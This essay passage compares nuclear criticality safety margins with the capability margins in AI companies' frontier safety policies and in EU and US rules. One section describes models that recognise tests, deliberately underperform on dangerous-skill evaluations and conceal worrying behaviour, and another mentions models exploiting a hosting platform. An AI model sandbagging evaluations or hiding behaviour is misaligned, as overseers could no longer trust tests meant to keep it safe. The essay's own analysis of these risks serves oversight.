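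Nobody can reliably convert even an accurate forecast of loss into a forecast of particular abilities. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said, in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. General capability indexes don't follow loss closely either. Techkoll reports that METR found no break in the Epoch Capabilities Index, or in METR's own index, to match the break in OpenAI's loss. With o3, capability had risen a lot while loss hardly moved.

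## What margins AI developers and rules require

Twelve AI companies have published policies for managing severe risks from their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that most of these policies define capability thresholds and compare evaluation results with them. Some companies have also adopted a capability margin below the threshold.

### How a capability margin works

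The margins in these policies combine a warning level with a testing interval. The warning level is an evaluation result somewhat below the threshold. When a model reaches it, the company starts to investigate or prepare safeguards. The testing interval is how much a model may change, or how much time may pass, before the company tests again. The warning level has to be low enough that a model that scores just below it in one test will still be below the threshold at the next.

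A company that tests less often has to allow for larger capability gains between tests, so it needs a lower warning level. But a lower level produces more false alarms, and each one may delay a model or make staff work on safeguards the model doesn't need yet.

### The first numerical margins

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) set numbers for how often to test models and how early the tests should give a warning. It measured growth in effective compute, which is roughly the computation that training a model would have taken without improvements in method. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for its tests to give a warning at one sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model.

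If a model falls just short of the warning level at one test, its effective compute will have grown fourfold by the next, to two thirds of the dangerous amount. The model would still need 1.5 times that compute to become dangerous, so training can continue while the company runs its tests.

In May 2024, the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used similar units, but its safety margin was no larger than the interval between tests. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still at least that far from a threshold.

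| | Anthropic, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute between tests | 4 times | 6 times |
| Time between tests for fine-tuning gains | 3 months | 3 months |
| Warning level below the threshold | 6 times | at least 6 times |
| Distance left at the next test, in the worst case | 1.5 times | none guaranteed |

A model could also undergo almost a sixfold increase in effective compute and almost three months of fine-tuning before either of Google DeepMind's two intervals required a test. Together, these gains might carry it past the threshold.

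How long these margins would last depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, and the remaining factor of 1.5 takes about two months. If progress were twice as fast, the remaining factor would last about one month.

That remaining factor also had to cover weak elicitation and any improvements discovered after the test. It looks small compared with the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied, most of which improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. Anthropic reduced the problem by testing with the best fine-tuning, tools and prompts it knew of, so the factor only had to cover improvements it had missed or that came later.

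Effective compute was also a weak unit for the margin. Anthropic proposed to track it through measures such as loss, which misses gains from reinforcement learning, so the three-monthly tests would have had to detect those gains.

When Anthropic tested whether a model could act autonomously, it counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it set the warning level at passing half the tasks. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each independent try would pass a task about 65 per cent of the time. Anthropic chose this standard because it expected developers could easily make such a model much more reliable.

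If a test gave a warning and the next level of safeguards was not ready, Anthropic would pause training. If Anthropic found that a model had already passed the dangerous level, it would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. Google DeepMind's response was looser, since it could put development or deployment on hold or design more precise tests.

### Why Anthropic dropped the number

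Anthropic abandoned the sixfold buffer in October 2024, after about a year. It acknowledged then that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions, because its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence. Some of its tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The company judged that these lapses created minimal risk.

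The new policy required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, supported by informal estimates of how further training and research might change the results. Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but now allowed six months before retesting a model for gains made after training, because the earlier three-month deadline had left its staff too little time to improve the tests.

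Anthropic had good reason to drop a figure it could not measure, but outsiders could have held it to that figure more easily than to any other part of the margin. Two competent people can disagree about whether the same results show that a model is far enough from a threshold, and the policy included no way to settle the disagreement.

### Arguing that a model is incapable

An affirmative case of this kind is an example of what *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls an inability argument. Testers first work out how someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. They then design safer proxy tasks that a model must be able to do if it can carry out those plans. Finally, they fine-tune the model on the proxy tasks and show that it still fails.

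The conclusion also assumes that fine-tuning brings out the model's real ability, that nobody improves the model enough to change the result while it is in use, and that the testers are about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous plans. Clymer and colleagues expect the last assumption to be hard to justify, because testers are unlikely to find the best scaffolding for every task. They suggest that developers could instead argue that further advances in scaffolding will be too small to make the model dangerous.

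An inability claim is convincing when a model fails even the easiest proxy tasks after thorough fine-tuning. If the model nearly succeeds, modestly better scaffolding could let it succeed. The claim is therefore conservative only if the margin is large compared with the combined error in its assumptions, and a developer usually doesn't know how large that error is.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability arguments and then, as models improve, on arguments that control measures would stop a capable model from doing harm. Anthropic had begun to make this change by February 2026. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the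 analysis its policy required for models above the threshold.

### Deriving a threshold from acceptable risk

How well a margin works depends on how well its threshold is set. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes a capability threshold from a risk threshold, which is the highest acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given severity. For example, a company might accept at most one chance in 10,000 a year that its model contributes to a disaster of a certain size. Analysts would then describe how such a disaster could happen, estimate how its likelihood rises with the model's capability, and set the capability threshold where the estimate reaches one in 10,000.

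The main advantage of a risk threshold is that the company has to say what it is trying to prevent and how much risk it will accept. The main drawback is that nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely those harms are. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions. They think regulators should eventually set the acceptable level of risk, because companies impose much of the risk on other people.

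A capability threshold based on a risk estimate is as uncertain as the estimate. If the danger starts at a lower capability than the analysts thought, a margin that covers only testing errors may leave the model above the dangerous level. A company would need to allow for errors in both the threshold and the tests, or choose a deliberately cautious threshold.

### Policies in late 2026

None of the three companies in the next table has a numerical margin in its current published policy.

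| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | July 2026 | April 2026 | April 2025 |
| In place of a number | Regular reports that argue the overall risk is justified | Alert thresholds with an unquantified "safety buffer" | In practice, stronger safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal "governance function" | Company leadership, advised by a safety group |
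| At the threshold | Stronger safeguards, with a promise to delay only in certain competitive situations | A response plan, and release only if the remaining risk is acceptable | Safeguards before release, and for the higher threshold during development |

Anthropic's current policy has no warning level and no interval in effective compute. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on what its models can do, how it protects them and whether their benefits justify the risks. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

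The definition of one threshold still includes a number. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation plausibly explains much of the change. METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own capability index, just below double, and much of the estimate's uncertainty interval is above double. The index may not exactly match the policy's measure. The policy has no rule for such a case, so the people in charge have to use their judgement.

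Anthropic also clarified this threshold in July. It will not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace the same. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement, and steady progress is weak evidence of that. But an unusually large contribution from AI would be a useful early warning, because the overall pace could jump if the other factors stopped slowing it. Anthropic suggested that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but did not add any.

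The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on each Risk Report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

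### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained a stronger commitment that did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces this to the first version of the policy, under which Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

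On 24 February Anthropic (2026) released a rewritten policy that ended it. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own, because the danger depends on what every developer does. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

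Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. The first condition would be hard to meet now, since OpenAI matched Anthropic's record on the Epoch Capabilities Index within about a week in November. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

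The decision was still drawing criticism in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February change and objected that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, The Next Web reported.

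Anthropic anticipated part of the objection in its 2023 policy. In a footnote on when it could relax its safeguards, the company ruled out taking other developers' language models into account, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". If every developer excuses its own risk by pointing to the others, no margin will stop any of them. Anthropic replies that one company keeping its margin would not stop the others either. Both arguments can be right, and both support a rule that binds all developers. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough.

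### Google DeepMind's buffer

Google DeepMind has revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* three times since 2024. The current version (2026) keeps a safety margin but gives no figures for it. The company sets alert thresholds to show when a model might reach a dangerous capability level before the next full assessment. If progress becomes too fast for the margin to be adequate, the company may test more often or move the thresholds.

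The company carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It repeats this assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or much better performance, and the improvement could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. This saves work on minor updates, but it relies on lighter tests to identify the updates that need a full assessment.

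When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company investigates how close the model is to the dangerous level and prepares a response plan. If the model still seems far from that level and the risk seems acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious. But the company would be moving it just after an unwelcome warning, and unless the margin is given as a number, outsiders can't tell whether the company is correcting an error or reducing the margin.

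Google DeepMind now also tracks some lower capability levels, at which harm could be significant but not severe. These levels allow the company to act earlier, with proportionate safeguards. For misuse, it requires the remaining risk to be acceptable before it releases a model to outsiders, but not before it continues developing the model or uses it internally. In judging that risk, it may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and less well protected.

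An internal governance function makes these decisions, and the framework's governance section is one paragraph long. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the lower levels but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

### OpenAI and the Astra model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

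Fortune (2025) reported that, under the framework, OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Under its previous policy, OpenAI would not have released any model above medium risk.

OpenAI's Critical threshold was first seriously tested in August 2026. Over a few days, evaluations of Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, showed large gains in programming and hacking. The company's previous models had reached only the High level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

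On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company was responding to the Astra results and to an incident in which other OpenAI models had exploited Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

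OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that by 1 September the company had enough evidence to designate Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. Acting on "cannot rule out" had given it 25 days' warning. This worked as a margin of uncertain size, because OpenAI acted when its range of uncertainty reached the threshold, before its best estimate did. But OpenAI had to strengthen security around a model that already existed and might already have been above the threshold, and many tasks stayed on hold while staff moved them to safer systems.

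The episode is also relevant to Anthropic's argument about acting alone. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and it remained among the leading developers. That pause was too short to show what would happen to a company that stopped for six months.

OpenAI has since said it will change the framework. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains.

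### The European Union's safety margin

European rules require a margin more directly. The EU's AI Act places obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market or society. A company can show it meets these obligations by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

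Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, based at least partly on capability, or justify other criteria for deciding what is acceptable. When they apply these criteria to a model, they must include a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk and takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

| Uncertainty about | Examples in the Code |
|---|---|
| The source of the risk | Capability improves after the assessment |
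| The assessment | Testers fail to elicit the model's full ability, or similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past |
| The safeguards | Someone circumvents, disables or subverts them |

The Code covers more than the early company margins, which mainly allowed for growth in capability between tests. A company that follows the Code in good faith has to consider how accurate its past assessments were, which is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a measured bias. It also has to allow for safeguards failing, even if it has estimated the model's capability correctly.

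Companies still choose the size of the margin. The Code sets no minimum margin and no method for combining the three uncertainties, so a company could discuss each one and conclude that a small margin was appropriate. Google DeepMind's current framework describes later gains in capability and the failure of safeguards in nearly the same words as the Code, but lists them as factors that its assessment "could take into account".

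If a risk is not acceptable once the margin is applied, a signatory must reduce it before going ahead, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's binding requirements. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission request information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To enforce the margin, officials would have to show that a company's choice of margin was inappropriate, which is harder than showing that it fell short of a fixed number.

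### California and New York

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a capability margin. SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a framework that explains how they define and assess capability thresholds, apply safeguards and decide whether to deploy a model. New York's law takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. A developer may include a margin in its framework under either law.

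Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates the safety framework it has published. A margin written into that framework could therefore become enforceable. The fine also gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises, because a court could easily tell whether a developer had tested after a fourfold increase in effective compute but would struggle to decide whether a buffer had been adequate. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in a separate document, so promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy do not automatically carry the penalty.

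### An assessment of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares what twelve companies had promised with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each company on 65 weighted criteria and gives a quotation and a reason for each score. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and who is responsible for the decisions.

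The results ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Its lowest score would have been 39 per cent, for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds, while it would have scored 75 per cent for governance. Companies can copy governance from other industries, but some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

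Stelling and colleagues recommend building safety margins into the thresholds because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. They found that every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Without a stated limit on risk, a company can't show that its capability threshold is in the right place or that the margin below it is wide enough.

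Many companies also avoided firm commitments on major decisions, using phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause in development. Several measured their risk against that of competitors. Two months before Anthropic ended its unilateral commitment, Stelling and colleagues warned that this practice could weaken standards across the industry.

The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. They also involve judgement, and SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the assessment, helped develop the framework that the criteria come from. A different team might have ranked the companies differently. The finding about undefined risk is more robust, since anyone can check whether a published policy contains a measurable limit.

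### Outside checks

When a company sets its own margin, outsiders need access to the evidence to judge whether the margin is wide enough. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they inspect. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

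OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. The four organisations publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Redactions can still matter a great deal. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR could use the redacted evidence to reach its conclusions, but readers had to trust METR's judgement.

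Anthropic's policy also requires a full outside review of a Risk Report, but only if the report covers a model above the automated research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times and must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its conclusions.

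These reviewers can make it harder for a company to exaggerate how far a model is from a threshold, but they can't stop a release or order a wider margin. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, but this doesn't focus on whether the resulting decisions were sound.

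## Which parts of the nuclear method carry over to AI

Setting a limit on k takes more than a formula. The engineer knows that danger begins at k = 1, has experiments to check the calculation against, and needs a regulator to accept the margin. The nuclear method relies on seven conditions of this kind, and AI developers fully meet none of them:

| Nuclear condition | Nearest AI counterpart | Does it hold for AI? |
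|---|---|---|
| A threshold fixed by physics | Capability thresholds that companies choose | Missing |
| Experiments with known answers | Tasks a model has solved, and later tests with better setups | In part |
| A theory of which experiments resemble the new system | Experts' choice of proxy tasks | Missing |
| Known laws of change | Trends in scores, computation and loss | In part |
| Long experience of how large errors get | A few comparisons of early and later results | Missing so far |
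| A system that does not react to being tested | Checks for deliberate underperformance | Missing |
| A regulator that approves the margin | EU enforcement powers and outside evaluators | In part |

### Where danger begins

Every fissile system becomes critical at k = 1, whatever happens outside the building. A capability threshold is a judgement about when a model's abilities could lead to serious harm, and that also depends on what other people do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, describes capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves. A model that finds software flaws does less damage if companies repair them quickly, and more if many criminals can use it. The level at which this skill becomes dangerous can therefore change while the model stays the same.

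There may also be more than one such level. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, point out that deep practical knowledge of biology could make a model dangerous, and so could an unusual ability to learn new skills or to plan and delegate. A model could be well below the threshold for one of these and still be dangerous because of another. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) similarly argued that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, but that no narrow capability separates peaceful AI from harmful AI.

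A nuclear margin never has to cover doubt about where the danger begins, but an AI margin does.

### Known answers and relevant tests

AI testers can discover that they underestimated a model when someone later gets it to perform better, but they have no equivalent of a critical experiment to confirm that an estimate was right.

Estimates of the harm an AI model might cause are even harder to check. Analysts can compare flood risk estimates with flood records, but the AI catastrophes that worry Jackson and colleagues have not happened, and there are few good records of near misses. Researchers also need to know what attackers achieve without AI to work out how much it helps them. This baseline gets harder to observe as more attackers use AI, and it may disappear.

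Nuclear analysts also need to know which experiments are relevant to a new system, and they can calculate this from the nuclear data the experiments and the system share. AI testers choose proxy tasks because experts think an attacker would need the skills involved. The testers have no comparable way to calculate how an error on one task carries over to another.

AI abilities tend to improve together, so a score on one task is some evidence about others. But Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), safety researchers at the AI Now Institute, a group critical of the AI industry, doubt that general tests can show that a system is fit for a particular use. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* compares such tests with aircraft certification, in which authorities approve a particular design against requirements specific to it.

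### Laws of change and experience of error

An analyst can use the law of radioactive decay to calculate how much plutonium-241 will remain in a cask after 40 years. AI forecasters have only trends, which are useful for deciding when to test again but can change without warning. Training computation is a poor substitute for a law because its relation to capability changes as algorithms improve, as Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. OpenAI's first framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Collman and colleagues object that this assumes a 1.5-fold increase will never produce a dangerous ability, which nobody has shown.

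AI evaluation also has little experience of past errors to draw on. The NRC staff could base their minimum administrative margin of 0.02 on decades of validation and on code errors that users had found. The evidence for AI consists of METR's repeated measurements of a few models, the elicitation gaps on one puzzle benchmark, and scattered similar results. Participants in the 2026 workshop also complained of under-reporting and the lack of a standard format for results.

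More records would help, but an error measured on one generation of models may not apply to the next.

Even long experience and good theory leave room for surprises. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test was about three times as powerful as its designers had predicted, because they had wrongly treated the lithium-7 in the fuel as inert.

### A test subject that may react

The k of a tank of uranium solution does not depend on whether anyone is assessing it, but an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Collman and colleagues expect highly capable models to be able to underperform on purpose. They add that researchers who found a worrying behaviour in a model have sometimes also found the model trying to conceal it.

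A model that underperforms only on tests of dangerous skills would undermine the statistics behind a margin. The nuclear 95/95 standard uses the errors in the benchmark experiments to estimate the error in the new system. But this model would look accurately measured on harmless tasks, so its errors there could not be used to estimate its error on dangerous skills. That error would also have no obvious upper limit, since a model could in principle show almost none of an ability it has.

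A model too weak to recognise a test, or to plan around it, is more like the tank because it cannot deliberately underperform. For stronger models, a capability margin is only as reliable as the evidence that they tried their best on the tests. METR's review of GPT-5's written reasoning provided evidence of this kind, but nobody knows how often such a review would miss a model that hid its intentions well.

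### Who approves the margin

In the nuclear, aviation, food and pharmaceutical industries, governments commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and inspectors check that companies comply. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* contrasts this with AI, where companies mostly govern themselves. The EU has since gained the power to investigate and fine developers, so this condition now partly holds for AI.

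Like an AI developer, a US fuel plant proposes its own administrative margin. But NRC reviewers can compare the proposal with a usual value, a minimum and a list of acceptable justifications, and they can refuse it before the plant operates. European officials have no such reference values for AI. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but according to Jackson and colleagues there is no agreement on what that is.

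Nuclear regulators have considered AI mainly as equipment for nuclear sites. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* describes a joint British, US and Canadian paper about managing such systems according to how autonomous they are and what would happen if they failed. The three agencies state in the paper that it is neither a requirement nor official guidance (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024).

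A regulator can also come under pressure to accept a smaller margin. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns of initiatives to lower nuclear safety thresholds so that companies can build plants faster. The NRC's recent proposals do not change the limits on k for fuel storage, but they show that an approved margin lasts only while the regulator is willing to defend it.

### Principles that don't depend on physics

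Some nuclear habits make sense even where most of these conditions are missing, though they are harder to put into numbers.

Nuclear engineers measure the error in a calculation before they set a limit. In 2023, Anthropic chose a sixfold buffer before measuring the error, and later found that it could not measure the buffer. The principle of measuring first applies to AI, but it has an important weakness there because a measured elicitation gap is only a minimum, and so is any allowance based on it.

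They also give no credit for favourable errors. An AI developer might want to, because benchmarks often overstate how well models do real work. Naam compared benchmark results with work inside OpenAI and found an overstatement by a factor of 33. If time horizons double every 131 days, that factor equals almost two years of progress, and a developer could use it to argue that a model above the threshold is still safe.

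Nuclear practice gives no credit for a bias that overstates the danger, because errors may balance differently in another setting. The same reasoning applies to AI, since tests that overstate a model's value as an employee may still understate what a persistent attacker could get from it. But refusing credit would cause more unnecessary restriction in AI than in the nuclear case, where the biases are usually no more than a few per cent. A developer who ignored every sign that its tests were too easy might restrict harmless models for a long time.

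As in nuclear safety, an AI margin should be wider for conditions further from those tested. METR's estimates become less reliable for tasks longer than those in its tests, so a judgement about such tasks needs a wider margin. Nuclear analysts can often estimate how much wider to make a margin because they can calculate how strongly k depends on the untested data, but AI testers can't yet do this for an untested skill.

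Keeping a separate allowance for unknown errors may matter more for AI than for nuclear fuel. Without one, a company might add up the problems it knows about and treat the total as the whole uncertainty. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends an "ample buffer" for risks that nobody has foreseen. The nuclear figures don't help in choosing the buffer's size, because a margin of 0.05 in k has no equivalent on a scale of hacking ability and the experience that supports the nuclear number doesn't exist for AI.

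Checking again after a change is the easiest principle to apply. A new version of a criticality code needs new validation, and a retrained model needs new tests for the same reason. Clymer and colleagues propose that each argument for a model's safety cover a fixed period of use, after which regulators would reassess it, as they do when they renew nuclear certifications.

It is much harder to apply to changes that the developer can't see, such as those in copies of released weights. Toh and Jain argue that tests of a released model say little about its derivatives. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from an open model for under $200. Removing a model's refusals is different from giving it new abilities, so this experiment is stronger evidence against relying on safeguards than against relying on a capability margin.

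### Whether company frameworks are overconfident

Collman and colleagues made the most direct attack on AI companies from this angle, comparing five company frameworks, dating from 2023 to early 2025, with practice in older industries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published the essay as its authors' personal views. They write that to run a nuclear plant legally, operators need such deep understanding and so many overlapping safeguards that the plant can often recover even from several unprecedented failures.

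They objected mainly to the companies' assumption that their tests would give a warning in time. OpenAI's framework, for example, let the company investigate and overrule a test that made a model look too dangerous, but gave it no way to detect when a test had missed a danger. They also wanted every company to publish an estimate of the total risk it was creating, including risk from dangers nobody had identified, and to state how much risk it would accept. They would settle for a guess, provided others could criticise it and the company kept updating it.

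The EU's Code of Practice and OpenAI's decision to restrict Astra before having proof of danger both make some allowance for missed dangers, but neither is the published estimate of total risk called for in the essay.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that AI companies can learn from nuclear power, but stresses that their frameworks must prepare for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged. Nuclear engineers can often estimate probabilities from how frequently components have failed, while AI companies rely more on expert opinion. The Forum adds that AI has many more uses than a power plant, that its benefits and dangers often come from the same abilities, and that much of the risk comes from deliberate misuse.

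These are good reasons why an AI company can't produce a nuclear-style number, but they don't justify a smaller margin, since a nuclear analyst who lacks relevant experiments has to add margin. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when the uncertainty is too large for any margin to cover. Collman and colleagues think a company should stop unless it can justify the risk, while the companies mostly prefer to continue with safeguards and revise their frameworks as they learn.

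The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges that companies may cause gradual "risk creep" if they judge a model only by the risk it adds to what competitors' models already create. In contrast, a fuel plant's limit on k doesn't depend on how close to critical other plants run.

### Estimating the probability of harm

AI researchers have also borrowed probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear power. This method estimates how likely an accident is, whereas a limit on k sets how far a system must stay from an accident. The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale attempt to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Its analysts broke possible accidents into smaller events, such as a pipe breaking and then a pump failing to start, and combined the probabilities.

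Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment for AI by asking assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and to record the assumptions behind each choice. They gave up on precise probabilities because AI lacks the necessary history of failures and has no separate parts with known failure rates. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

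Another method that Jackson and colleagues review starts with historical data on attacks. Experts estimate how much a given benchmark score would raise the chance of success at each step, and a computer then simulates the whole attack many times. Most such simulations assume the steps are independent, which can badly distort the result. Suppose an attack has five steps and an AI model has a 50 per cent chance of success at each. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. If success at all five depends on the same underlying skill, the attack could succeed up to 50 per cent of the time.

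Modelling the connections is difficult, because five quantities have 10 possible pairs and ten have 45. Scenarios that nobody included are also a problem. The workshop's participants thought many current estimates were effectively lower bounds on risk, while setting a threshold calls for an upper bound.

Probabilistic assessment is therefore more useful at present for choosing between safeguards than for setting a capability margin. Two analyses can give different estimates of the expected damage from an attack and still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. A margin depends on the absolute level of expected damage, which these methods estimate least well.

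### Objections to the comparison itself

Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies benefit from comparing themselves with the nuclear industry while ignoring what made that industry safe. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in daily life. Engineers still set numerical targets for safety equipment. At the strictest of four standard levels, the equipment may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

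In Starr's view, technical experts should estimate risks, and democratic institutions should decide which to accept. AI companies do both, and their frameworks use phrases such as "large-scale catastrophe" where a safety engineer would expect a number. Khlaaf and Myers West also object that capability tests are not safety evidence, because they measure what a model can do, while a safety assessment examines how a particular system could cause harm where people use it.

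Their argument is strongest for the military and critical systems they mainly discuss, where an unreliable model can kill people by failing. It is weaker for misuse, because a model's ability to do the task is a large part of the danger. They also regarded many of the capabilities that worry AI companies as speculative, which was easier to defend in April 2025 than after the advances in hacking that led OpenAI to restrict Astra. Their point about who should decide what risk is acceptable does not depend on how capable the models are.

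AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that treating AI like nuclear weapons inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. This objection is to copying treaties and international agencies, and has little bearing on how a laboratory should allow for errors in its tests.

### Fermi's reactor

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and an online supplement, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI use the first nuclear reactor to argue that margins are of little use without understanding. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago raised the reactor's k to 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold, before Fermi shut the reactor down.

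The growth was slow because fission releases a small share of its neutrons late, when its products decay. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) puts this share at 0.6 per cent. Counting only the immediate neutrons, k was 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow without the late ones. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Prompt criticality, the point at which the immediate neutrons are enough to sustain the reaction, was only about 0.65 per cent further on.

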